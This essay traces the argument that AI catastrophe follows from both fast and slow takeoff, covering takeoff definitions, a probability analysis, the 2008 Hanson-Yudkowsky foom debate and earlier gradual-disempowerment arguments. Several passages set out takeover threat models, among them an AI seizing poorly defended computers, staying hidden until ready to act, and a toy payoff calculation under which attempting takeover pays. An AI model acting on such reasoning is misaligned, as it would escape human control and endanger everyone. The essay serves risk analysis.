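# History of the claim that AI catastrophe follows from both fast and slow takeoff

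## The claim and the terms it uses

In discussions of AI risk, a takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Researchers have argued for about two decades over whether it would be sudden or drawn out, and many of them cared because a drawn-out takeoff looked safer. *AI takeoff*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, lists Vernor Vinge and Hans Moravec, two early writers on superhuman machines, among those who thought a "soft" takeoff safer than a "hard" one. The usual reasons, given in *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, are that society gets time to respond and coordinate, and that no sudden jump in ability outruns the safety measures in place.

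Some writers claim that catastrophe is the likely result whether AI capabilities jump suddenly or rise gradually.

"Catastrophe" needs a definition because accounts of sudden and gradual takeoff do not always predict the same outcome. In *The Problem*, a 2025 essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the expected outcome is human extinction. *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* describes a more mixed outcome, in which most biological humans die or die out some 10 to 80 years after a smooth takeoff, or give up their humanity faster than they would like. A definition that covers both is human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. With a definition this broad, two people can agree on "catastrophe either way" and still picture very different events in the gradual case.

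Most versions of the claim start from misalignment, meaning that an AI's goals differ from those its makers intended. MIRI divides the problem into outer alignment, which is choosing the right goal, and inner alignment, which is getting the system to adopt that goal. MIRI considers inner alignment the more basic problem with present methods, because training rewards a system's behaviour without verifying its goals.

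### The logical form

Laid out in steps, the argument is short:

1. If takeoff is fast, catastrophe follows.
2. If takeoff is slow, catastrophe follows.
3. Takeoff will be either fast or slow.
4. So catastrophe follows.

This argument is a case split, meaning that it divides the future into fast and slow takeoff and draws the same conclusion from each. The form is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of the first three lines. Nearly all the supporting reasoning is for lines 1 and 2, each of which stands for a separate argument, called a branch argument.

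The arguments for the fast and slow branches have little in common. The best-known fast one appears in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a diagram of the book's reasoning, states the thesis that a plausible default outcome of a superintelligence explosion is the extinction of human civilization. The usual mechanism for such an explosion is recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI and each gain makes the next easier. Even if this argument is correct, it does not show what would happen without an explosion.

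The slow branch needs its own arguments, and writers have offered at least two. One concerns the first critical try, which is the first time anyone runs an AI able to take over. According to this argument, nobody could undo a failure at that point, and humanity gets only one such try even if AI develops slowly. The other is gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and the state. The arguments for the two branches are separate, so they can have separate histories, and people often suspect that those for the slow branch came later.

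### What "fast" runs together

*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* opens with the complaint that "slow", "fast" and "discontinuous" can mean entirely different things depending on who uses them. In *More Was Possible*, a review of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Clara Collier (2025) describes fast takeoff as the belief that AI will go "rapidly and sharply" from subhuman to superhuman. "Rapidly" and "sharply" describe two different properties, and older uses of the term often also imply that a single project pulls ahead of everyone else.

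Duration, the simplest of these, is the clock time from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond that. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* recounts that Bostrom sorted takeoffs by duration into fast (minutes, hours or days), moderate (months or years) and slow (decades or centuries). In the looser usage common since then, a fast takeoff lasts hours to months. A slow takeoff is one in which weaker AI transforms the world before the strongest AI arrives, even if it takes only a few years. A three-year takeoff can therefore count as slow today, though Bostrom would have called it moderate.

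A discontinuity is a jump in capability well above the earlier trend. Katja Grace, a researcher who has looked for such jumps in the history of technology, measures their size by how many years of progress at the old rate would have produced the same gain. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* uses a more mathematical test. Progress is discontinuous if a graph of capability, or of its rate of change, contains a step, and merely fast if a single steep curve, such as a hyperbola, describes it throughout. Both tests depend on the choice of earlier trend. A forecaster in 1800 who extended the progress of the previous hundred years would have missed the Industrial Revolution, and might have called it a discontinuity even though no single year contained a leap.

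Whether one project pulls ahead is also a separate question from how fast takeoff is. The economist Robin Hanson, who argued against Yudkowsky in a 2008 debate, expected that AI could bring fast growth, with the economy doubling in months. But he denied that one project would outstrip the rest of the world, as Yudkowsky expected it would.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for one actor to dominate the world. The size of the lead required depends on the competition. The forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might be too little today. By the same reasoning, an AI that could overpower the world of 2015 might not overpower a world already full of slightly weaker AIs. An actor that gains and keeps such a lead may form a singleton, which Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines as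 a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the major features of its territory. The alternative is a multipolar outcome, in which many AIs or AI-using groups hold comparable power. *Paths to singleton* treats a singleton as very likely to last once it exists, whereas a multipolar world might or might not last.

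Fast takeoff at most tends to go with a singleton, and slow takeoff with a multipolar world. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 7* (2014), Katja Grace's reading-group post on Bostrom's book, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that very fast change could give one project a decisive strategic advantage, especially if it surprised everyone else, and saw little reason to expect one otherwise. But *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a defence of the Yudkowsky and Soares book against Collier's review, allows that several AIs could take off roughly in parallel, even very quickly.

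### Continuous and still quick

Duration and discontinuity diverge most often in practice, because a takeoff can be fast without any sudden jump. The blog post *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, where no point is much higher than the point a millimetre away, but the slope is still too steep for anyone to want to ski down.

*What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* describes a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who measures takeoff as the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of economic tasks to AI that could automate all of them. Even assuming no sudden kinks in progress, Davidson gives about a 15% chance that takeoff lasts less than a year and about a 60% chance that it lasts less than five years.

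A commenter under *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* uses made-up numbers to show how this could happen. In the example, ability rises smoothly with training computation. Training AI that can transform the economy takes 3 × 10³³ operations, and training superintelligence takes 10³⁴, a little over three times as many. Developers who triple their computation each year would cross that gap in about a year, without any sudden jump in ability. The post itself suggests that a smooth takeoff may well reach superintelligence earlier than a sharp one, because AI starts speeding up AI research sooner.

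This is a problem for line 3 of the argument. If "fast" means hours to months and "slow" means that weaker AI transforms the world first, a takeoff can be neither. A few laboratories could make steady progress for two years, until one of them has a vastly superhuman system, while the economy outside stays much the same. That takes too long to be fast, and it isn't slow because weaker AI hasn't transformed the world first. Such a case is plausible. Davidson separates a takeoff in capabilities from a takeoff in impact because deployment decisions and bottlenecks can hold impact back. The commenter with the computation example tentatively expects that if AI arrives soon and improves mainly through software, very superhuman systems could come before the world economy grows at close to 25% a year.

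One fix is to define one case as whatever the other is not. Christiano, who defines takeoff speed by how long world output takes to double, did this by defining "fast" as "not slow". The two cases then cover every takeoff, though not a future without one. But the argument for the case defined by negation then has to cover more scenarios. If "slow" just means "not fast", the argument about slow takeoff has to cover the two quiet years in the laboratories, and a story about humans losing influence as AI spreads through the economy hardly applies to a world where AI has not yet spread.

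### The argument in probabilities

Few people hold lines 1 and 2 as certainties. Write C for catastrophe, F for fast takeoff and S for slow takeoff, and assume that some takeoff happens and that the two cases cover it without overlap. Then

P(C) = P(F) P(C|F) + P(S) P(C|S)

where P(C|F) is the probability of catastrophe given that takeoff is fast. The total is a weighted average of the danger in the two cases, and the weights are how likely each case is.

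An invented example shows how much depends on the second term. P(C|F) stays at 0.5 while a shift in opinion lowers P(F) from 0.8 to 0.2.

| If the chance of catastrophe in a slow takeoff is | Total when P(F) = 0.8 | Total when P(F) = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.14 |

In the top row, the total falls only from 0.48 to 0.42 when people largely stop expecting a fast takeoff. The slow branch's share of that total rises from about a sixth (0.08) to about three quarters (0.32). In the bottom row, the same shift removes two thirds of the danger. So once fast takeoff looks unlikely, the claim depends mainly on the slow branch.

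Real disagreements fall between those rows. In the comments on *The Problem*, a critic of MIRI judges that an AI takeover looks about three times less likely if people have three years to work with roughly human-level AI before it becomes obviously superintelligent. Using a third of 0.5 as P(C|S) in the example lowers the total from 0.43 to 0.23.

Since P(S) is 1 − P(F), the formula also rearranges to

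P(C) = P(C|S) + P(F) [P(C|F) − P(C|S)]

The bracketed term is how much takeoff speed changes the danger. When it is zero, P(F) drops out, and one can estimate the danger without a view on takeoff speed.

The probabilities a writer gives for each case depend on where they draw the line between fast and slow takeoff. Someone who counts a six-month takeoff as slow will move some frightening scenarios from F to S, and will report a higher P(C|S) than someone who counts it as fast, even if the two agree about every possible future. Moving the line doesn't change the overall probability of catastrophe. Comparing two people's figures for slow takeoff is therefore of little use without checking where each of them drew the line.

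### Three claims under one slogan

"We lose either way" can stand for any of three claims, and people often defend one when a critic has attacked another.

The boldest version of the claim is that catastrophe is likely under both fast and slow takeoff. This is a demanding claim, because the overall risk is an average of the risks in the two cases, weighted by how likely each case is, and so can't exceed the larger of them. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% if governments make no aggressive near-term response. If someone shares that figure but gives fast takeoff only a 20% chance, slow takeoff would have to carry a risk of at least 87.5% to bring the total to 90%, even if fast takeoff meant certain extinction. An argument that slow takeoff is worrying is far from enough to establish a risk that high.

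A more modest claim is that both fast and slow takeoff carry a serious risk of catastrophe. If the risk is 10% in either case, it is 10% overall. That does not make catastrophe likely, but many people would think it enough to justify drastic policy, because a catastrophe would kill everyone. Collier made this distinction in the comments on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a defence of the book. Collier accepted that building superintelligence carries an unacceptably high chance of killing everyone, but denied that Yudkowsky and Soares had shown that outcome to be certain without some radical discontinuity.

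The last claim is that speed is not a premise, so no case split is needed. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne analyse an argument of this kind with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Neither premise includes a timescale. Yudkowsky similarly told Collier that the book's arguments do not depend on fast takeoff. By contrast, speed is central to AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed*, in which AI may make events move faster than people can react, as when a car with perfect brakes hits something because the driver had no time to press them.

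A premise can depend on takeoff speed without mentioning it. If a decade of work with weaker systems would teach developers how to align stronger ones, then "they will destroy humanity" is less probable in a slow takeoff than in a fast one, and the bracket in the formula is not zero. The test is whether learning that takeoff will be slow should lower one's confidence in any of the premises. Collier thinks it should. The reply in the defence of the book is that practice on weaker systems may well help, but that aligning them is an easier problem.

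In the comments on *The Problem*, one of MIRI's critics also criticized the exposition, using the analogy of someone who fears an invasion of the United States, is unsure which coast it will strike, and wants a bigger army either way. The critic argued that this person should still not describe only an East Coast landing, because readers then couldn't check whether the reasoning holds for the West Coast.

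## The 2008 debate over sudden takeoff

In November and December 2008, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on the blog Overcoming Bias about whether an AI could improve itself so quickly that it would end up running the world. Carl Shulman and James Miller contributed guest posts. MIRI published the series as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, in 2013. According to a forum entry of the same name, Hanson and Yudkowsky discussed the same themes in person at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011. The book includes a transcript of that event and Yudkowsky's 2013 technical report on takeoff dynamics, "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics".

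Yudkowsky's post "Recursive Self-Improvement" defined "foom", or hard takeoff, as a rise in ability that takes "weeks or hours rather than years or decades", happens inside one system, and leaves that system far smarter than anything else around. He imagined such an AI getting to molecular nanotechnology by ordering custom proteins over the Internet with a 72-hour turnaround. His argument, which Bostrom would take up in his 2014 book, was that an AI would improve its own design, the improvements would compound, the gain would stay with the project that made it, and the AI's goals would then determine what happened to everyone else.

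### An AI that improves its own design

Yudkowsky sees history as a series of processes in which each shapes the next but hardly changes the ones before it. Natural selection produced human brains, people used their brains to invent science, and engineers used science to build bridges. Building a better bridge doesn't improve the engineer's brain, and even a discovery about thinking changes the brain little. The first person to work out Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising beliefs in light of evidence, could not rewire their own brain to follow it.

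An AI could use its abilities to improve those same abilities. Suppose its programmers ask it for a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. This looks like any other engineering problem, except that the AI itself runs on the old algorithm. If it finds a better one, it can install it and start the next problem with a better memory.

Yudkowsky compares this to a bond. An investor who spends the $10 interest each year has collected 10t dollars after t years. An investor who buys more bonds with it earns interest on the interest. In symbols, a quantity that used to grow as y = mt now obeys

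dy/dt = my

which has the exponential solution y = e^(mt). He did not think anyone could describe a real self-improving AI by solving equations like this. The equation was his reason for refusing to extend old trends: "The future contains a feedback loop that the past does not."

Yudkowsky argued that a feedback loop is not enough for a foom, and gave two examples of loops that stopped. A compiler that optimizes its own code gets perhaps 50% faster once, then has nothing left to improve. Eurisko, a program Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1980s, got noticeably better by modifying some of its own rules of thumb, but stalled after a few more changes. Yudkowsky thought the outcome depended on how many further improvements each improvement brings, a number he called k by analogy with a nuclear reactor. The reaction in a uranium pile dies out if each neutron leads to 0.9994 more, and grows if each leads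 to 1.0006. So he expected self-improvement to "either flatline or blow up". A takeoff at a pace people could follow would need exactly the right law of diminishing returns, a narrow possibility he called the soft-takeoff keyhole.

Yudkowsky's evidence that k could exceed one comes from evolution. Natural selection, working without insight and under roughly constant pressure, selected for better brains and doesn't seem to have hit diminishing returns on the way to humans. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*, and the human brain is only about three times as large as one would expect in a primate of human size. If a blind search didn't hit diminishing returns over that period, he reasons, an intelligent designer that keeps getting better shouldn't either.

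The evolutionary record is decent evidence about how intelligence rose to the human level, but much weaker evidence about what happens beyond it, where a sudden takeoff, or "foom", would have to occur. Yudkowsky concedes that intelligent designers might run into diminishing returns where blind evolution did not.

### The keyhole

The claim that a takeoff will miss the human timescale is the weakest part of the argument. One commenter under Yudkowsky's next post, *Hard Takeoff*, correctly objected that m in the equation can take any value, so the equation doesn't separate fast takeoffs from slow ones. The doubling time is ln 2 divided by m, so ability doubles about every year if m is 0.7 per year and about every ten years if m is 0.07. A weaker feedback loop doesn't have to flatline either. If dy/dt = my^p with p a little below one, ability still grows without limit, but at a falling percentage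 rate. "Flatline or foom" therefore needs another premise about how large m is or how quickly the opportunities run out.

Another commenter complained that somebody who disclaims quantitative prediction can't also rule out a six-month takeoff. Yudkowsky replied that these are different problems. Predicting the exact path of the asteroid Apophis is hard, but one can still estimate how small a gap it would have to pass through to hit Earth.

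He estimated the gap a few days later, in *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*, for AI running on processors that perform two billion operations a second. If it fooms at all, he says, it will probably do so in fewer than 10¹⁵ sequential operations or in more than 10¹⁹, because the region in between "isn't all that wide a target". At that processor speed, 10¹⁵ operations take about six days and 10¹⁹ take about 160 years, which is why he forecast less than a week or more than a century.

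How wide the gap looks depends almost entirely on the scale chosen for comparison. Yudkowsky asks the reader to consider an exponential scale from the Planck time, a tiny unit from fundamental physics, to the age of the universe. The scale covers about 61 powers of ten and the gap covers four, so a forecaster who spread belief evenly over the scale would give the gap less than 7%. Yudkowsky concedes that this is "a pretty naive version" of the argument, and the naivety matters because no processor does anything in a Planck time. On a scale from one hour to ten thousand years, which is still generous, the same gap takes up half.

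There is also reason to expect AI progress to happen on human timescales at first. As a commenter under *Hard Takeoff* pointed out, humans do all the early work of improving an AI, possibly for many years, and even a very intelligent AI would at first rely on the human economy for parts.

### Other routes to a sudden jump

Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff* describes several ways besides self-improvement that an AI's ability could jump, including a sudden gain in computing power. He imagines an AI on a thousand processors that would need fifty years to make the improvements it has already planned. It then takes over poorly defended computers on the Internet, or earns enough to rent a great many. He supposes that ten thousand times the computing power might make the AI only ten times faster. That would still cut fifty years to five, and since every later improvement would also run on the larger hardware,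 the extra computing power could push the AI past the point where improvements start to multiply. Five years is too slow to count as a hard takeoff, so this route still depends on improvements compounding.

A related argument was that hardware had already advanced far beyond anyone's understanding of how to use it. Processors in 2008 ran at about 2 billion cycles a second, while a neuron fires about 100 times a second, a ratio of 20 million to one. If researchers learned how to make computers think well, the speed of thought might jump suddenly. Yudkowsky also took the gap between humans and chimpanzees, whose brains have much the same anatomy, as a slight hint that general intelligence has a threshold. He called it only a hint because the two lineages have been separate long enough for plenty of gradual change.

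He expected the real explosion to begin when an AI could do AI theory well enough to rewrite a standard textbook on the subject. One commenter found this reassuring, because people might get years or decades of warning if nothing explodes before then. Another answered that humans probably couldn't react even to a takeoff of six months, since the AI could stay hidden until it was ready to act. This is an early argument that a slower takeoff would end the same way, though "slower" here still means months.

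### Why the gain would stay in one place

Hanson doubted that one system would get far ahead of the rest of the world. Yudkowsky answered in "Permitted Possibilities and Locality" that AIs would find it hard to trade what they learn. Suppose two AIs each see an apple for the first time and form their own concept of it. Whatever they then work out about apples is, in effect, in two different languages. Translation is even harder if their designs also differ. Programmers in 2008 could buy data for a new AI system, such as a database of chess games, but not ready-made understanding to plug into it.

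Improvements to an AI's own code would be even harder to trade, because a buyer with a different design would have no use for them. By the time AIs understood one another's designs well enough to trade such improvements, they could do AI theory, and Yudkowsky thought one of them should already have taken off by then. The compounding gains from self-improvement would therefore stay with the AI that made them.

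Yudkowsky acknowledges that this is an inference from the state of the field in 2008, and writes that anyone who expected things to change would have to make that case. He also allows an exception for AIs that their makers deliberately build alike. The barrier therefore depends on how much the designs differ, and it would be much lower if the field settled on one common design.

The last step concerns the winner's goals. In the comments on Hanson's post "Total Tech Wars", Yudkowsky offers a toy calculation for an AI with a decisive lead and goals that take no account of people. Sharing its technology and trading is worth 10 units to it, and taking over the universe is worth 1,000, so it will take over. Well-meant but careless goals don't help, because an AI whose makers tried to teach it to value happiness by rewarding it for pictures of smiling people might fill the galaxy with microscopic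 smiley faces. He thought a foom could go well only with what he called Friendly AI, an AI whose makers had got its goals right before it took off.

Although he does not say so, his invented numbers imply that the motive to take over does not require a sudden jump. If a failed attempt is worth nothing and the AI maximizes its expected score, it gains by trying whenever its chance of success is above 1%, since 1% of 1,000 is 10. Capable rivals would make success less likely, but an AI with these payoffs would still want to try unless its chance fell to 1% or less. This last step would also work in a slow takeoff if someone could show that the chance of success stays high enough.

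### Hanson's objections

Hanson opened the debate in "Fund UberTool?" by imagining a firm that plans to develop a set of tools that help to improve one another. The firm would keep the improvements secret and emerge only when its costs were low enough to dominate most industries. He asks what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. Tools have always helped to improve other tools, but Hanson counts at most three bursts of such improvement in human history that substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

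Hanson's real example is Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools for building better tools. Engelbart's team built a working hypertext system, and in 1968 it showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing and on-screen text editing. Few people have been so right about an important technology so early. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed, and its tools don't seem to have made it radically productive, even at improving those tools. Hanson argues that this is because useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

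Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's case lacked the important ingredient, because better software did not change the brains of the people using it, and the loop of improvement still ran through those brains. This is a fair distinction, and it limits how much the example can prove, but it doesn't show that an AI's loop would be stronger. In a comment on "Recursive Self-Improvement", Hanson noted that one can describe a new thing as entirely new or as another instance of something familiar, depending on which features one picks out. He and Yudkowsky disagreed about which features mattered.

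Hanson returned to the small insights in a 2010 post, "Is the City-ularity Near?", which compared minds to cities. Land in New York is enormously valuable because of what surrounds it, and the city's basic layout dates from the time of horses and typewriters. Somebody with a deep theory of cities could in principle design a far better one, sell the land for trillions, and use the money to conquer the world. Nobody worries about this, because cities work mostly through a great many details, which improve gradually. Hanson thought the same was true of minds. If he was right, an AI that redesigned itself would have to make many small repairs, each requiring its own effort, and no single change would make it vastly better.

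Hanson's other main objection concerned sharing among competitors. "Friendliness Factors" lists conditions that determine how far the best competitor in a field gets ahead of the rest. The gap grows when quality depends on a few crucial choices and when past winners find it easier to win again. It shrinks when information leaks, when competitors use common standards, and when firms need supplies from one another. Hanson observed that farming and industry had produced much less lopsided outcomes than some earlier innovations in the history of life, which he attributed mainly to information leaking more easily. Yudkowsky agreed that the listed factors matter, but the two disagreed about where AI falls on them.

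Hanson also used the historical record against Yudkowsky's stack of processes. In "Eliezer's Meta-level Determinism", part of an exchange that June, he argued that if changes near the top of the stack matter most, the arrival of human culture should have raised growth far more than farming or industry did. But the three transitions look similar in size when measured by growth rates. This is a loose test, since Hanson admitted he didn't know enough about the first humans to comment on what caused the transition to human culture.

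The day after Hanson summarized the dispute in "Stuck In Throat", Yudkowsky wrote that Hanson objected to the "local" part of foom while most critics objected to the "fast" part. But Hanson had just named speed as the hardest part to accept, for a reason that connects speed to locality. If ability doubled every hour, takeoff would end in far less time than one team's usual lead over the next, so the others could never catch up. If takeoff lasted much longer than a typical lead, the second and third teams would arrive while it was still going on.

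### Brain emulations

Hanson thought that the first human-level machines would probably be brain emulations, or ems, computer simulations of particular human brains. A forum summary of his 22 November 2008 post, *Emulations Go Foom*, describes the post's scenario as the takeoff he considered most likely. Building ems requires good brain scans, accurate models of brain cells, and cheap computers, but no theory of intelligence.

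In "Total Tech Wars" Hanson explains that the effect of brain emulations, or ems, depends heavily on whether scanning, cell models or cheap computers come last. If scanning and cell models are ready first, ems will replace human workers gradually as computers get cheaper. If computers are already cheap and only a cell model is missing, whoever finds it could suddenly gain enormous wealth. So one group could gain a sudden lead even on the route Hanson favoured, though he didn't think it would have to use that lead to take over.

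People have since remembered Hanson as the advocate of slow change. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, which looks back at the debate, says he expected AI to change the world gradually, much as farming and industry had, with inventions building on one another over decades or centuries. This fairly describes how he thought progress accumulates, but omits how fast he thought the economy might then grow. Hanson's future is better described as shared than as slow, which makes the debate an imperfect precursor to the later argument about takeoff speed.

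### A future with many winners

Hanson did not expect a foom, but he largely accepted what would follow from one. In "Stuck In Throat" he agrees that if an AI really could take over the world within a week, and nobody could stop others from building one, the only reasonable strategy would be to build a friendly one first. He disputed those assumptions, but later told Yudkowsky that he might well join the effort if they were true.

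Hanson thought that talk of a winner-take-all race could help bring one about. If each side believes the other is set on total victory, each has reason to stop sharing and fight, whatever the technology is like. Yudkowsky replied that this is true only for technologies in a middle range, such as nanotechnology, where sharing keeps one party from getting far ahead. He thought AI would give somebody the chance to take over even if everyone tried to share.

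In "Singletons Rule OK", Yudkowsky calls a future of many competitors without a singleton "obviously abhorrent". He argues that if many parties can attack one another, they will spend vast resources on defence. Without a central system of property rights in space, they will race to grab it, and the fastest and greediest settlers will win. The owner of a star system could also torture captive minds in private, and nobody could intervene. He thinks a good future needs a singleton, or at least some stable worldwide rules.

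The frontier race was Hanson's own idea. Yudkowsky cites two of his papers for it, "Burning the Cosmic Commons" (1998) and "The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier" (2008). So at least one bleak account of competition without a ruler had been published ten years before the debate, and it did not depend on a sudden jump in AI. This is evidence against the idea that people thought of such dangers only after foom had gone out of favour. But the account describes waste and greed among the stars, and it leaves open what happens to humans during takeoff.

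In "Permitted Possibilities and Locality", Yudkowsky grants for the sake of argument that many AIs trade improvements freely, so that no single one takes off alone. "The humans are not out of the woods," he writes, because biological brains can't use the improvements, and people become "like a country that no one can invest in". An economist might answer with comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even when one is better at everything. Yudkowsky replies that workers also cost something to train, supervise and check. An AI that thinks at computer speed would spend what feels to it like a year explaining a problem to a person, and would get back a slow answer that was probably wrong.

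This is a good argument that people would lose their jobs, but it doesn't by itself show that they would lose everything, because people who own property can live without working. Hanson relied on something like this when he wrote in "Total Tech Wars" that most conflicts take place "within systems of peace and property", where winners rarely do others much harm by spending their gains. He granted that new technologies leave some people worse off overall, but he still preferred interdependent, profit-seeking firms to a project that aimed to rule, partly because he feared the war that creating a singleton might require.

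Shulman, whom Hanson quotes in the same post, found a weak point in this. Biological humans can keep their wealth in a world full of ems only if the ems are obedient and controllable. But a government with a lead could use the same control to fill its forces with loyal ems, disarm its rivals and end the competition by setting up a singleton. Shulman thought a likely alternative to such a project was a competitive future with very unequal access to its benefits, "and perhaps worse". His objection doesn't depend on an AI improving itself overnight, and it seems the hardest to answer of those raised against Hanson's future in these posts.

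### Whether anyone argued from both cases

In *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*, Yudkowsky gives several reasons to expect a hard takeoff, but he doesn't argue that catastrophe follows from both fast and slow takeoff. His reasons are the feedback from self-improvement, the steep climb from chimpanzee to human ability, and the ease of adding hardware, and he says that a hard takeoff could follow from any one of them alone. An earlier post, "Underconstrained Abstractions", also describes the disjunction as many reasons why growth might contain "an upward cliff". The title of the later post could suggest an argument that reaches the same conclusion in every case, and the post includes an example of one. A prosecutor says that the defendant killed either to hide an embezzlement, or out of jealousy, or in revenge for a blocked promotion, and that it was murder in any of these cases.

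The disjunction was meant to raise the probability of a fast takeoff, and how much it does so depends on how independent the reasons are. Three independent routes with a 30% chance each would give about a 66% chance that at least one works, but if all three must work or fail together, the chance is still 30%. Yudkowsky's second and third reasons both rely on the comparison with chimpanzees, so the gain is probably smaller than it would be with three independent reasons. One commenter complained that Yudkowsky kept showing that foom was possible but wrote as though he had shown it was inevitable. Another put the chance of a single AI suddenly fooming and killing or enslaving everyone below 1%, but added that even a 1% risk is serious.

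Yudkowsky discusses slow takeoff in these posts but treats it as something that won't happen. He says an AI that needs more than a century to take off will lose out to one that needs less time. In "Permitted Possibilities and Locality" he allows that programmers might push an AI fairly smoothly up to average human ability, but he rules out that it could keep improving smoothly past the smartest humans without an explosion. He also rejects the hope that events will move slowly enough for people to react, comparing the danger to a reactor that can kill before anyone draws breath.

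His argument about many AIs trading improvements comes nearest to the case split, since in it humans lose whether one AI takes off or a whole economy of them does. But the two cases differ only in the number of winners, and takeoff is fast in both. Miller suggested in a comment that Hanson and Yudkowsky were partly talking about different periods, and that a long age of ems might come before any intelligence explosion. Both of their scenarios could then happen in turn, but neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky built an argument for catastrophe on that possibility.

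In the comments on "Singletons Rule OK", Yudkowsky wrote that if he came to believe a hard takeoff was impossible, he "wouldn't pass directly to the worst-case scenario". He would work instead on enhancing human intelligence, on uploading human minds, or on AI that does not take off. In the post itself, he added that if minds couldn't improve themselves fast enough to take over, uploads might set up a constitutional order under majority control. This doesn't prove that he thought a slow takeoff was safe, because he also had hopes for a fast one, in the form of Friendly AI. But in 2008 he treated the absence of a fast takeoff as a reason to make new plans, whereas he later told Collier that his case did not depend on fast takeoff.

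## Arguments that a slow transition could go wrong, before 2018

Well before anyone contrasted fast and slow takeoff, several people described gradual transitions that end badly. They wrote about evolution, wages and dependence on machines, and their arguments don't require a sudden jump in ability.

### Selection against what people value

Bostrom published the essay "The Future of Human Evolution" in 2004. He'd had a half-written draft since 2001, according to a message from him that Wilson quoted and answered on a mailing list (*Re: The Future of Human Evolution*, 2004). In the essay, he disputes the comfortable assumption that evolution tends towards better forms of life.

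Bostrom imagines human minds running on computers, where they can copy and edit themselves. Some spend part of their earnings on things they enjoy for their own sake, such as art, jokes and friendship. Others put everything into work and making more copies. These minds multiply faster, so they eventually make up nearly the whole population. In a bleaker version, minds save money by replacing their parts one by one with standard modules until they are highly capable but no longer conscious, which leaves a rich and complex civilization containing nobody whose welfare matters.

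Even a small difference in growth rates can eventually leave one group with a tiny share of the total. In an invented example, one group reinvests everything and grows by 10% a year, while another spends a tenth of its gains on enjoyment and grows by 9%. If they start out equal, the second group's share falls to 1% after about 500 years. Digital minds might complete a round of growth in a month instead of a year, in which case the same decline would take about 42 years.

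A group can lose share without dying out, though. The second group in the example still gets 9% richer every year. For competition to destroy it, the others must also take its property or bid up the price of something it can't live without.

Bostrom's remedy was a singleton, because only a single decision-maker could stop whatever multiplied fastest everywhere. In the 2008 posts on competition, Yudkowsky gave a similar reason for wanting one. The proposed remedy for a slow takeoff is therefore the same world order that makes a fast takeoff so dangerous if the wrong AI sets it up.

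### Drifting into dependence

*Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), an essay in the magazine *Wired*, brought the idea that people might slide into depending on machines to a wide audience. Bill Joy was chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. The essay's passage about this idea comes from the manifesto of Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people. Newspapers printed the manifesto in 1995, and Joy found the passage in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil.

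Kaczynski supposes that machines can do everything better than people, and describes how people might lose control without deciding to give it up and without machines seizing it. People let machines make more of their decisions because the machines' decisions work out better. Society becomes so complex that people can no longer make the necessary decisions themselves. By then, switching the machines off "would amount to suicide".

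Kaczynski expects this if people let the machines decide. If a small elite keeps control instead, he argues, it will no longer need anyone else's labour. A ruthless elite might exterminate everyone else, a milder one might persuade them to have fewer children until they die out, and a kind one might keep them as something like pets.

Kaczynski made this two-case argument more than a decade before the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate. But his cases differ by who controls the machines, and both can unfold slowly. He also doesn't predict extinction in the first case, saying only that humanity would be at the machines' mercy and that nobody can guess what they would do.

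Joy showed the passage to friends, including the computer designer Danny Hillis. Hillis responded instead to Kurzweil's scenario of humans merging with robots, saying that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. That answer would offer little reassurance about the drift Kaczynski described, which happens because people get used to each step.

Joy also quotes Hans Moravec, who argued that in a completely free market, robot industries would compete with one another for matter, energy and space, driving the prices of all three beyond what humans could pay. "Unable to afford the necessities of life", biological humans would disappear, much as most South American marsupials did after better competitors arrived from the north. Moravec thought governments could prevent this, perhaps for a long while, by taxing the robots' output to support people, but he evidently didn't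 expect humans to last even in a soft takeoff.

Joy himself mainly feared that robots, engineered organisms and nanomachines could copy themselves, so that one accident or one malicious person could do unlimited damage. The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* (2000) complained that sensationalists had focused on the Kaczynski extract and missed this fear. Joy deserves credit for taking the drift argument seriously in public, but he didn't originate it.

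### Takeoff speeds in *Superintelligence*

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gives a strikingly favourable account of slow takeoff for a book that warns of catastrophe. It is also where one would most expect to find the full argument that catastrophe follows from both fast and slow takeoff, since it sorts takeoffs by speed and considers worlds with one winner and with many. Speed matters to Bostrom because it affects what people can still do. In a fast takeoff, only preparations already in place can help. In a moderate one, governments can use existing institutions but can't build new ones. In a slow one, people can try one approach after another, train experts and negotiate treaties, and better solutions would make most of the early preparations obsolete.

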